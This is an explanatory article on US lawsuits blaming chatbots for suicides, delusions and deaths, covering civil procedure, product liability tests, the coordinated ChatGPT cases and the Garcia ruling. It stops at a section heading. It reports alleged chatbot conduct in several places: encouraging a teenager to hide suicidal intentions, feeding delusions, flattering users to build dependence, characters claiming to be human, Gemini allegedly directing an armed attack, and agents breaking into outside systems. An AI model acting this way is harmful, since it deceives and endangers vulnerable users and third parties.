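# Lawsuits over chatbot harm and what they reveal about AI developers

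## How does a lawsuit over a chatbot work?

In a chatbot harm lawsuit, people who blame an AI chatbot for a death, an injury or a mental breakdown bring a civil case against the company that built it. They usually ask for money, and sometimes also for a court order to change the product. Two groups of plaintiffs' lawyers say they filed the first American wrongful death suit against an AI company in October 2024. The suit was against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, as well as its founders and Google. The lawyers describe it as the first in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which grouped twelve later cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. American states began to sue in 2026.

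These cases also matter to people concerned with catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or damage on a scale no company could pay for. Courts are working out what a developer owes to the people its system hurts, and companies have to hand over internal documents in the process. How useful this would be after a catastrophe depends on what a lawsuit can establish, which changes a good deal between the initial filing and the end of an appeal.

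### From complaint to appeal

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) gives their account of what happened and the legal claims based on it. Matthew and Maria Raine opened their case against OpenAI on 26 August 2025 with Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2025). Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in ways that fostered dependence, and that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no safeguard ever ended the conversations. A complaint doesn't prove its allegations, though the figure may turn out to be correct. Much of this one rests on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for what plaintiffs believe but don't know first-hand. The Raines also sue ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors, whose names they hope to learn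 later. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The company can ask the judge to end the case early with a motion to dismiss (in California state courts, a demurrer). The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy. OpenAI asked a Florida court for such a dismissal in September 2026, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. Federal judges also require the alleged facts to be plausible. A trade secret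 suit against OpenAI by xAI, a rival developer, failed for that reason in June 2026. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets.

Losing a motion to dismiss proves nothing against a company. In a case about a medical device, a California appeal court explained that the plaintiff would "ultimately have to prove" that proper reporting of the device's problems would have reached her doctors in time, but at the outset she needed only to allege a causal connection. The passage appears in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), one of the model instructions that California judges read to juries. The October 2024 case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, survived a motion to dismiss in part and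 then settled before the court reached the merits, so no court has found that the chatbot caused that death.

Discovery is the stage of a case in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. It can begin before the judge rules on the complaint. When Judge Stephen Murphy paused the grouped ChatGPT cases in February 2026, he halted further proceedings on challenges to the complaints and barred discovery motions, but the two sides still had to confer in good faith over problems with any discovery already under way. The plaintiffs' lawyers in those cases expect to go through terabytes of data and to question company staff and experts. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, point out that a company that eventually wins on the law may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments to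 the other side well before trial. Discovery can establish that a document exists and what it contains, but the two sides will still dispute what it means, often under court orders that keep it from the public.

After the evidence is gathered, allegations no longer suffice, and either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. In November 2025 a Los Angeles court refused summary judgment to Meta, Snap, Google and ByteDance in three cases over harm to young users of social media, according to *Judge Rules Social Media Giants Must Face a Jury* (2025), an announcement by the law firm Panish. In one of them, Claims Journal (2025) reported, Judge Kuhl reasoned that the company might be liable for harm from infinite scroll itself, even if the feature also led a user to harmful content. The ruling established only that a jury could find for the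 plaintiff on such evidence.

At trial, a jury, or sometimes a judge alone, hears the witnesses and decides whether the plaintiff has shown that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. The loser can then appeal, but the appeal court does not hear the witnesses again; it mainly checks whether the trial judge got the law right. An appeal may therefore settle little about the facts. In August 1970, falling lumber struck Ray Barker as he scrambled away from a high-lift loader on a California building site. He sued the loader's maker and lost before the jury. Tobriner (1978), writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, reversed the verdict because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong definition of a defect. More than seven years after the accident, Barker had won the right to another trial, but nobody had found the loader defective.

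### What the plaintiff has to prove

The Raines bring seven claims, and other families bring much the same ones. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, add a claim that OpenAI deliberately aided and encouraged suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Strict product liability holds a defendant liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. A manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular copy, such as a flaw that makes one soda bottle in ten thousand explode. A design defect, which chatbot plaintiffs usually allege, is present in every copy. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that someone suffered harm, and that the defect was a substantial factor in that harm. These claims require a product, but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", as National Law Review's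 *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes.

A product with a sound design can still be defective if it comes without a proper warning. For strict liability on this ground, failure to warn, the plaintiff must prove all of the following beyond the basic facts of sale and harm:

- The risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted scientific knowledge, when the defendant distributed the product.
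- It was a substantial danger in foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse.
- Ordinary consumers would not have recognised it.
- The defendant did not warn adequately, and the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm.

The law holds a maker to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so a company cannot avoid liability by failing to look for risks. But the claim fails if the injury would have happened even with a good warning. The Raines allege that a warning would have led them to prevent or monitor their son's use of the chatbot. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, predicts that companies will contest this kind of causal link.

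Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant negligently designed or supplied the product and that this negligence substantially contributed to the harm. The Council's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* quotes the formula for judging a design, which weighs the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of a precaution that would have avoided it. In principle, negligence depends on the company's conduct, whereas strict liability depends on the product, and Tobriner insisted that a careful maker can still be liable for an unsafe design. A later California appeal court saw no practical difference between negligence and strict liability in design cases. Conduct certainly matters for punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the loss it caused. The Raines seek them, alleging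 "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users.

A family can bring a wrongful death claim for its own loss, and the estate can bring a survival claim, which is one the dead person could have brought. The Raines use a survival claim to seek damages for Adam's suffering before his death. Both kinds of claim require an underlying wrong, such as a defect or negligence.

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its usual remedies are court orders and the return of money, so it suits plaintiffs who want a company to change what it does. The Raines use it to allege that ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. In November 2026 four nonprofits used the same law much more broadly. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and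 SpaceX's AI companies over alleged incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. No injured user is among the plaintiffs. These claims too are allegations, and no court had tested them when the nonprofits made them.

### Two tests for a defective design

Barker's appeal left California with two definitions of a design defect, and a plaintiff needs to satisfy only one. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the risk-benefit test requires the maker to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. Tobriner reasoned that the maker knows most of the relevant facts, such as the cost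 of a safer alternative.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has a feature that stores what users tell it and brings it up later. A woman types that she *thinks* her doctor wants her to double her dose of a medicine. Three weeks later she asks about her dose, and the chatbot replies that her doctor doubled it. She takes the doubled dose and ends up in hospital.

Under the consumer expectations test, her lawyer would argue that anyone can see what went wrong, because people do not expect a program to turn their own guess into a doctor's instruction. The jury would not need an expert to explain what consumers expect, and the company could not defend itself by proving that the feature does more good than harm. But the judge would first have to decide whether ordinary people can form minimum safety expectations about this kind of failure. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI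 No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a complicated product may still qualify, since the question is about the product in the circumstances of its failure. The company would reply that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes, or that the technology is too new for settled expectations. If the judge accepted the argument about novelty, the case would go forward on risk and benefit alone.

For that test, a jury may consider how grave the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost by it. Suppose the feature has 40 million users and causes 120 serious dosing errors a year, or three per million users, while its reminders prevent 400 serious cases of missed medicine. Suppose also that a cheap change, storing a note of who said it with each memory, would have cut the errors to 20 and still prevented 390 cases of missed medicine.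 The original design prevents 280 more serious cases than it causes each year, and the alternative would prevent 370 more than it caused. A jury could well call the difference an "excessive preventable danger", the phrase California courts use. If the company had never measured any of this, the lack of evidence would hurt its defence, because it has the burden of proof.

Comparing designs will be harder with real chatbots, because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given sentence, let alone say what a different design would have produced. Arnold & Porter expect these claims to succeed or fail on evidence of feasible alternatives. Developers can also raise misuse as a defence, but it defeats a strict liability claim completely only if the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the harm.

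### Grouped cases and binding rulings

When many people sue one company over the same product, a coordinated proceeding can put similar cases from several courts before one judge. The ChatGPT cases in California are grouped in proceeding No. 5431, which began with five cases from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. The lawyers who asked for it argued that appeal courts had said very little about chatbots and that separate judges might issue inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported them. The Raines, whose case was older than most of the others, opposed the grouping, as did a bank suing in another case. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and coordination does not decide who is right. It also does not cover federal cases. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause a suit against OpenAI over two deaths because the state cases would not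 resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

By August 2026 the California cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the families still did not know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

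Courts can't try hundreds of cases at once, so they often start with a bellwether trial, the trial of one representative case from a large group. Both sides see how a jury reacts to the evidence, which helps them estimate what the other cases may be worth in a settlement, though the verdict does not decide those cases. Social media litigation, which involves thousands of claims, is further along than chatbot litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) described March 2026 verdicts in California and New Mexico against companies, with a first federal bellwether trial set for that June.

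A verdict sets no precedent for other cases. A trial judge's ruling on a legal question can be persuasive precedent, meaning that other judges may follow its reasoning if it convinces them, but they often disagree. In 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a design claim, reasoning that Facebook is more like a service than a product, while a federal trial judge in the same state examined each platform feature separately. Neither ruling was binding on the other judge or on the Florida judge in Garcia.

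Binding precedent, which lower courts must follow, comes from appeal courts. Tobriner's two tests bind every California court because they come from the state's highest court. The First Appellate District in San Francisco would hear appeals in the ChatGPT cases, and its published decision on a question such as whether a chatbot is a product would bind trial judges across California. Judges in Florida or New York could still rule differently.

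### The plaintiff record

Lawsuits build a plaintiff record against a defendant or an industry, made up of documented victims, court rulings, and documents and testimony obtained under legal compulsion. These arrive at different stages and deserve different degrees of trust. The complaint identifies a victim, with a name, a date and often a chat log, but the cause of the harm is still only alleged. Rulings begin with the first motions and gain most of their force on appeal. Compelled documents and testimony come from discovery, so a case that settles early may add a victim and a ruling to the record but very little about what the company knew.

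## Who has sued, and over what harms?

By 1 December 2026, one judge in San Francisco had 33 lawsuits over ChatGPT before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Two years earlier, there was little more than a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI. Most plaintiffs are people who used a chatbot, or their families. A few are relatives of someone a user killed. Of all the plaintiffs, these relatives are most like people harmed in a catastrophe, most of whom would never have used the system responsible. No trial has tested the accounts that follow.

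### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Megan Garcia filed Garcia v. Character Technologies in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleges that he had spent about ten months talking to Character.AI's chatbots, especially one that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that the conversations became romantic and sexual. She says that he withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that in their last exchange it asked him to come home to it. She blames the company for making its characters seem human and offering them to children without adequate safeguards.

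Google became a defendant because of its history with Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and in August 2024 Google rehired them in a deal that also gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. Character.AI expressed sorrow over the death, pointed to new safety features and asked the judge to dismiss the case. She let much of it proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled in January 2026.

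Unlike Sewell, who used a product built for role-play, Adam Raine started with homework. According to Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and a month later he asked it about California's rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. His parents allege that ChatGPT replied with sympathy and follow-up questions but did not suggest that he see a professional. In December he told it that the thought of suicide was calming. They say it replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

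The Raines allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources that the Raines dismiss as perfunctory. When Adam said he was close only to his brother and to ChatGPT, it told him that his brother had met only the version of Adam that he let his brother see. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to notice and stop him, it urged him to keep his intentions hidden. Five days before Adam's death on 11 April 2025, it allegedly offered to draft a note to his parents.

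These claims are about a chat log, so they are fairly easy to check. But the quotations are a small selection from thousands of chats, and OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused the death, relies on other parts of the log. The Raines also make claims about the company itself. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, sped up the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and bypassed safety steps, that unnamed employees overrode advice to delay, and that investors pushed for speed. They also say OpenAI built features to foster dependence, including a lasting memory of personal details and a tendency to flatter. The family could describe these features without inside information, but only OpenAI's files and staff can show why the company chose them or what anyone said about the launch.

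### Seven suits in one day

On 6 November 2025 two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco, one of them with the Lanier Law Firm. Four came from the families of people who had died by suicide: Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions, and Madden and Irwin also report suicidal thoughts. Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe over about three weeks that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics with world-changing uses.

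All seven suits, like the Raines', concern GPT-4o. Of the eight alleged victims, only Lacey and Raine were minors, so a rule that protected only children would have left out the other six. Survivors can provide evidence that the families of the dead cannot, because they can testify about what they themselves believed and when, and doctors can examine them.

In the four suits over deaths, the families allege that OpenAI violated California's statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Shamblins also allege manslaughter. The claims are civil, but the families use the criminal statutes as the standard of care that OpenAI allegedly failed to meet, which lawyers call negligence per se.

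Much of this comes from the lawyers' summary in the papers behind the Superior Court of California's order, and that summary contains mistakes. It gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and it lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are alive. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommends the document as helpful but warns that it is partisan.

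Similar suits followed in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued in San Francisco in July, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to end his life. Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective, had filed a complaint there in May. Tech Observer reports his allegation that OpenAI never responded to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. Proof of this would matter more than most chat logs because it would show that the company had been warned about a danger to a particular user.

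*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more plaintiffs filed suit in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same day. Two of the private plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, say that Hill had longed to communicate with someone she had lost and that Works had wanted information he could trust.

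Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, who had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. His father says the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and philosopher Marcus Aurelius. ChatGPT allegedly took on the role of a philosophical mentor, brought up dark ideas unprompted and, once he spoke of suicide, romanticised death instead of ending the conversation. Tech Justice Law says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, though this is a lawyer's summary of a foreign police file.

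Mathias died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. OpenAI may be able to argue that the first eight suits concern an old model and old safeguards. That argument would be harder to make in this case if Habib's allegations prove true.

### When the user kills someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. That December their estates sued OpenAI separately, both blaming GPT-4o for feeding his paranoia. First County Bank, represented by the law firm Edelson, sued for Adams's estate in state court in San Francisco and also named Microsoft, OpenAI's business partner, as a defendant. Emily Lyons, represented by Hagens Berman, sued for Soelberg's estate in federal court there.

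Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause the federal case in April 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports his reasoning that the model might have encouraged delusions in a way that led to Adams's death without leading to Soelberg's suicide in the same way, or the reverse. Daily Journal adds that Seeborg saw a particular difficulty with the failure-to-warn claim because it depends on which risks the defendant knew about. A company might know that some users harm themselves without knowing that one might attack a relative. Seeborg was deciding only whether one case should wait for the other, but plaintiffs whose relatives never used ChatGPT will have to deal with this distinction between self-harm and harm to others.

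A victim's family filed an eight-count federal complaint against OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). One count is negligent entrustment, the claim that someone handed a dangerous thing to a person they should have known would misuse it. The textbook example is lending a car to someone who is visibly drunk. OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans, so this count may depend on what he typed and whether any person or automated system at OpenAI noticed.

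A suit against Google over its own chatbot, Gemini, falls somewhere between these groups. Joel Gavalas sued in federal court in California in March 2026 over the suicide of his son Jonathan, who was 36. He alleges that Gemini persuaded Jonathan that it was conscious and in love with him, and sent him, armed, to a site near Miami's airport to carry out an attack that never took place. Google responded that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Only Jonathan died, but by his father's account strangers were nearly hurt as well.

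### Drug and medical advice

The plaintiffs in several suits from 2026 say that somebody followed dangerous advice from ChatGPT. These suits have less to do with attachment or delusion.

Leila Turner-Scott, another of Tech Justice Law's clients, sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of her son, Sam Nelson, who overdosed at 19 after asking ChatGPT about drugs over a long period. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the medicine keeping her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a plaintiff who survived. He says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had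 a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries.

In some ways these plaintiffs have a simpler case to explain to a jury. A doctor can say whether a tapering schedule was safe, and nobody has to explain how months of conversation affected a person's mind. But the patients were already ill or at risk, so OpenAI can argue that the illness caused the harm, or that an adult chose to follow a chatbot instead of a physician. Its position that ChatGPT is a service and not a product would also apply to these claims.

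### The order of 3 February 2026

On 14 November 2025, the organisations behind the seven November suits asked for one judge to hear their cases and the Raines'. They expected OpenAI to attack every complaint on the same grounds, probably including free speech. They also estimated that preparing the eight cases for trial would mean questioning at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. With separate judges, many of the same people would have to answer the same questions several times.

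Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it on 3 February. By then lawyers had given notice of four more cases, brought by First County Bank, DeCruise, Jacquez and Gray, bringing the total to twelve. The lawyers also listed a thirteenth case, Knowlton, in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but Murphy left it out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice. This may be why Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen.

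The order also paused discovery motions and challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. OpenAI, which supported coordination, had filed its own motion for a pause, but Murphy took it off the calendar because his order made it unnecessary. Edelson represented both opponents of coordination, the Raines and First County Bank, while other firms had requested it, so the dispute was probably partly about who would run the litigation. The Raines also had the most to lose from a pause because they had sued more than two months before anyone else in the group.

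When the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August 2026, he warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would reorganise the team if they could not work together, MLex reported.

Counts of the cases vary with the date and what each writer includes. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported an "initial batch" of ten in March. Some time after the leadership order, Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* put the number at 19. The figure of 33 dates from 1 December. It is unclear whether Schulman has set a first trial date.

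| Case | Filed | Court | Defendants | Alleged harm | Victim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Federal, Florida | Character.AI, its founders, Google | Suicide of Sewell Setzer, 14 | User | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 | User | In proceeding 5431, February 2026 |
| Shamblin, Fox (for Ceccanti), Lacey, Enneking | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Four suicides | Users | In proceeding 5431, February 2026 |
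| Madden, Brooks, Irwin | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles and San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Delusions | Users | In proceeding 5431, February 2026 |
| First County Bank | December 2025 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman, Microsoft | Killing of Suzanne Adams | Third party | In proceeding 5431, February 2026 |
| Lyons | December 2025 | Federal, San Francisco | OpenAI | Suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg | User | Judge refused to dismiss or pause it, April 2026 |
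| Gavalas | March 2026 | Federal, California | Google | Suicide of Jonathan Gavalas, 36 | User | Newly filed, March 2026 |
| Florida State shooting | May 2026 | Federal, Florida | OpenAI | Death in a mass shooting | Third party | OpenAI asked for dismissal, September 2026 |
| Hebert | 6 May 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI, Altman | Psychological harm | User | Filed as related to proceeding 5431, May 2026 |
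| Turner-Scott | 2026 | California state court | OpenAI, Altman | Fatal overdose | User | Filed by October 2026 |
| Florida pastor | 2026 | California state court | OpenAI | Delayed treatment, embolism | User | Newly filed when reported, 2026 |
| Epilepsy death | 2026 | California state court | OpenAI | Death after tapering medicine | User | Newly filed when reported, 2026 |
| Habib | 14 October 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI | Suicide of Mathias Habib, 15 | User | In the coordinated group, December 2026 |
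| Hill, Works | 14 October 2026 | San Francisco | OpenAI | Psychosis | Users | Expected to join proceeding 5431, October 2026 |

In another suit from that October week, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Their privacy claims do not require them to show that a conversation injured anyone.

### How the cases reach a few law firms

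Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center in 2021 to sue over the harm he believed social media was doing to young people. Tech Justice Law, whose founding director is Meetali Jain, takes cases for people harmed by technology products. The two organisations began looking into chatbots in July 2024 and filed Garcia three months later. By November 2025 they had six cases pending against Character.AI in federal courts.

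In the summer of 2025, Tech Justice Law prepared the first suit against OpenAI, building largely on findings and claims from the Character.AI cases, and then brought in Edelson to file it for the Raines. Tech Justice Law has since left that case. By mid-October 2026, it had filed about 16 complaints against OpenAI in California state courts, always with other firms. If all of them are in the coordinated proceeding, they make up nearly half of its cases. Rachel Lanier, one of the four lead lawyers, had recently helped lead the trial of a social media case that ended in a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube.

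Charbel Habib suspected something was wrong as soon as he saw a video his son had left. Lebanon's Internal Security Forces examined the boy's devices, and the family heard nothing for three months. The San Francisco Focal reports that Habib eventually contacted American lawyers, among them Jain. He can sue in San Francisco because a company has to answer claims where it has its headquarters, wherever the plaintiff lives. This also helps explain why Canadian, Chinese and Floridian families have filed in California.

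In November 2025 the two organisations said they were investigating dozens of other possible claims against OpenAI. Lawyers choose which claims to bring, and they have good reason to prefer those with a complete chat log and a victim with no history of illness. The 33 coordinated suits are therefore very weak evidence of how often ChatGPT harms people. The lawyers' papers cite OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, but dividing the number of suits by that figure would not give a rate of harm, because many injured people never sue and some who do may be wrong about the cause.

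### In what sense was Garcia first?

Whether Garcia was the first wrongful death suit against an AI company, as its lawyers say, depends on what counts as an AI company.

Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. His family sued Tesla in 2019 and settled in April 2024, six months before Garcia sued. Autopilot uses machine learning to interpret images from the car's cameras, so fatal errors by AI systems were already a subject of product liability suits. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash with Autopilot engaged. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. She was a bystander, like Suzanne Adams, and her family won the verdict before Adams's estate sued. Tesla contested the verdict.

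Before Garcia, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia in June 2023, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A state judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Walters had lost no money, and the journalist had not believed the output, so his case was a weak test of what a developer owes to people its chatbot injures.

The lawyers' claim seems right if it is narrowed to say that Garcia is the first American suit to blame a death on what a generative AI system wrote. The suit raises a new question for product liability because, unlike Autopilot, which steers a car, a chatbot can cause harm only through what a person decides to do after reading its output.

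Copyright plaintiffs forced OpenAI to disclose records before the chatbot families did. Authors had been suing the company since the summer of 2023, and news publishers followed. In December 2024 a New York judge gave the plaintiffs access to executives' social media messages, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. A magistrate judge in the same litigation later ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024, as Anderson Kill's *OpenAI’s Discovery Dispute* (2025) describes. The publishers wanted the logs as evidence about their articles, and a search for copied text would not necessarily find users in distress.

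## What did the court decide in Garcia v. Character Technologies?

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let Megan Garcia pursue all but one of her claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google. Conway's order (*Order*, 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157, M.D. Fla. 2025) was the first ruling in the Character.AI cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, so she didn't decide whether the app harmed Sewell Setzer or whether Google knew it was dangerous.

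### Is the app a product?

The defendants argued that Character.AI's app is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. Garcia called this an all-or-nothing approach and replied that the app might have some aspects of a service but also had many aspects of a product.

Florida takes its rule on strict liability from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The rule gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define "product". In new kinds of cases, Florida's highest court looks at the purpose of strict liability and at what courts elsewhere have done, and Conway did the same.

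She found that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products. In one case a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the judge held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its ideas. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge let a person hit by a Lyft driver sue the company over its app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. That judge treated the app as a product because the claim concerned how it worked rather than anything it expressed.

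Conway divided Garcia's complaint along the same line. She held that the app is a product where the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations themselves may have done the final harm, but reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That link matters to Garcia because without it, the company could argue that if anything hurt Sewell, it was words, which aren't products.

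### Sorting the features

Conway put the missing age check on the design side, and it is the easiest feature to sort, because an age check works the same way whatever the characters write. (It might not have helped Sewell by itself. He was 14, and until August 2024 the app's rating was for ages 12 and up, so the company would also have had to treat teenagers differently from adults.)

She also counted the characters' human mannerisms as design. Some of these aren't words, such as the ellipsis that appears beside a character's name as if someone were typing. Others, like "Uhm" and a nervous stutter, are text, but Garcia objects to them because they make a program seem human, not because of any idea they convey.

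Garcia objects to the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide because of what the words meant, so under Conway's distinction strict liability doesn't apply to them directly. Garcia has to argue that a defect in the app exposed her son to them.

Characters that insist they are real people are much harder to classify. "I am human" is a statement with a meaning, and Garcia says her son was harmed because he believed such statements. But the company could presumably have trained or instructed its characters to admit to being software, which sounds like a design decision. Conway didn't classify this feature when she discussed product liability. She would probably have called it design, because she later treated it as potentially deceptive conduct under Florida's consumer protection statute and referred to the defendants' "anthropomorphic design decisions".

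### Is the output speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Garcia answered that the company could not assert its users' rights and that the output was not speech.

The company won the first of these points. People in court can usually assert only their own rights, but judges make exceptions for sellers whose customers' rights would be harmed. In 1976 the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge, on behalf of her male customers, an Oklahoma law that allowed women to buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Conway thought Character.AI was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what the company could distribute to its users.

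Character Technologies still had to show that its users were receiving speech. The company compared its characters to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Judge Conway replied that the comparison depends on how a chatbot resembles these things. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through features such as dialogue and plot. Conway said the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

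Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts supporting a particular position merely carries out a human choice. She asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform has an AI tool remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to determine which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second example, and said she was "not prepared" to call it speech so early in the case.

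So she left open whether the output was speech, and the company could have raised the defence again once there was evidence. *The Listener's First Amendment*, a law review article, also attributes the refusal to the stage of the case. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project list the rejection of this defence among the order's "important holdings", which makes it sound more final than it was.

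### Can Google be liable for another company's app?

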